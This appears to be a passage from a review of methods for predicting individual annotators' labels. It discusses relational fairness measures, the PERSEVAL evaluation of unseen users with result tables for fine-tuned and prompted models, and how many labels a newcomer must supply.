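Predicting the majority label gives the second-lowest error rate, even though it wrongly implies that Cem agrees with everyone. The gap in agreement shows this mistake. It also picks up the swap, which the disagreement correlation misses. But neither measure detects when every label is wrong, so they can only supplement an error rate.

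A relational measure also needs pairs of annotators who labelled the same items. Par and VEN meet this requirement, but most pairs in CSC do not, and most pairs in MP probably share very few items.

Xu and Jurgens recommend relational measures for assessing fairness. They object that most studies report gaps between groups or individuals without saying which gaps would be unfair. Requiring an equal error rate for everyone doesn't work well here, because if one annotator answers at random, the only way to equalise the errors is to predict everyone else badly too. It would be fairer to compare how far each person's error is above their own lowest possible error, but that again requires repeated labels.

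### Predicting people who are not in the training data

All of the results so far in this section concern people whose labels the models had seen in training, and LeWiDi-2025 didn't test any others. PERSEVAL, the evaluation framework by Lo and colleagues, separates annotators, who supply the training labels, from users, for whom the model has to make predictions. It has several variants:

- The model may know a user's traits, such as age and nationality, or only an identifier, in which case it always gets a few of the user's labels as well.
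- The user's labels may be available during training, or only afterwards, as examples in a prompt.
- In the standard version, no text in the test set appears in training. In the extended version, it may appear there with other people's labels.

Lo and colleagues tested on EPIC, HS-Brexit, MD and two other datasets. MHS is a hate speech dataset with 7,912 annotators, and DICES has 123 people's judgments of the safety of 350 conversations with chatbots. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa, adding tokens for annotators' traits and identifiers to its input. For the standard version, the table gives pooled F1, macro-averaged for DICES and calculated on the positive class for the others.

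| Dataset | Text only | Traits | Traits and a few labels | Identifier and a few labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.555 | 0.542 | 0.550 | 0.534 |
| HS-Brexit | 0.567 | 0.558 | 0.544 | 0.512 |
| MHS | 0.688 | 0.691 | 0.689 | 0.692 |
| MD | 0.665 | none | none | 0.665 |
| DICES | 0.340 | 0.400 | 0.420 | 0.434 |

On the first four datasets, information about the user never raised F1 by more than 0.004, and on two it lowered the score. (HS-Brexit has only six people, so its result depends on very few users.) On DICES, it raised F1 by up to 0.094. But in the extended version, where the models had access to other people's labels for the same conversations, the gain on DICES was only 0.017, from 0.440 for the text-only model to 0.457 for the best model with user information. Those labels helped about as much as information about the user.

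They also prompted two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral, without training them. One version assigned the model the user's traits, one at a time, and took a majority vote of the predictions. Another version's prompt included five texts the user had labelled, chosen for their relevance to the new text.

| Dataset | Llama, text only | Llama, traits | Llama, five labels | Mixtral, text only | Mixtral, traits | Mixtral, five labels |
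|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.529 | 0.484 | 0.546 | 0.487 | 0.507 | 0.553 |
| HS-Brexit | 0.502 | 0.527 | 0.330 | 0.255 | 0.344 | 0.448 |
| MHS | 0.593 | 0.515 | 0.626 | 0.648 | 0.644 | 0.632 |
| MD | 0.556 | none | 0.613 | 0.538 | none | 0.531 |
| DICES | 0.290 | 0.298 | 0.355 | 0.232 | 0.256 | 0.306 |

Lo and colleagues write that every approach beat the text-only prompt except Mixtral on MHS, but their results contain other exceptions, including Llama with traits on EPIC and MHS. Adding five of the user's labels to the prompt helped in seven of the ten comparisons. As with Opt-ICL, some of the gain may come from information about the task rather than the user, and this comparison also lacks a prompt with another user's labels to test that.

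Lo and colleagues also calculate F1 for each user and average the results. On MD, giving Mixtral five labels per user barely changed the pooled F1, from 0.538 to 0.531, but lowered the per-user average from 0.495 to 0.398. The pooled score alone doesn't show how much worse the predictions got for the typical user.

Two of their other averages are easy to misread. F1 by text is far lower than pooled F1, for example 0.376 compared with 0.555 for the text-only RoBERTa on EPIC. Common software counts the undefined F1 of a text that nobody called ironic as 0, so the low average may be a poor measure of the model's performance. F1 by trait is an average over groups, such as generations, so it doesn't show how much the groups' scores differ. Two groups with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as two groups with 0.5 each. They take a higher average on MHS as a sign that the model is fairer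 to annotators grouped by generation, but judging fairness requires the separate scores.

### How many labels does a new person have to supply?

There is little evidence on how the number of labels per annotator affects prediction. PERSEVAL's prompts always used five labels per user. Chen and colleagues varied the number from 3 to 50 and saw no steady improvement, but they studied only four annotators.

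The formula for partial pooling gives a rough idea for the simplest habit, a constant offset. A person's own labels get the weight *n*/(*n* + *σ*²/*τ*²), so reaching a weight *w* takes

*n* = (*σ*²/*τ*²) × *w*/(1 − *w*)

labels. If the ratio *σ*²/*τ*² is 4, as in the earlier examples, a weight of 0.5 takes 4 labels, 0.8 takes 16 and 0.9 takes 36. The true ratio differs between datasets. Habits that depend on the text need more labels, because someone who is strict only about religion has to label some texts about religion before a model can notice.

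*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a language model's answers to a new user who has chosen between a few pairs of responses. It trains the model on more than a million artificial preferences to infer a user's taste from examples. Real people preferred its answers to an unpersonalised model's in 70% of comparisons. This shows that a model trained on artificial users can adapt to real ones. However, producing an answer someone likes is a different task from predicting their label, and people can prefer an answer without the model having inferred their tastes in detail.

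Singh and colleagues point out that *N* choices between two options can distinguish at most 2^*N* kinds of user. Five yes-or-no labels therefore distinguish at most 32 kinds, and fewer in practice, because most people give the same answer to an easy item.

Ignatev and colleagues suggest another way to handle newcomers, which they didn't test. A system could find the known annotator most similar to the new person, for example in background, and use that annotator's predictions. One could also measure similarity by comparing labels, but a handful of labels is too few. Suppose the newcomer would agree with one known annotator 80% of the time and with another 60% of the time. After five items labelled by all three, the better match has agreed with the newcomer more often only 64% of the time. The two are tied 21% of the time, and the worse match is ahead the other 14%. With hundreds of known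 annotators to choose from, the one who agreed most over five items would often be ahead by chance.
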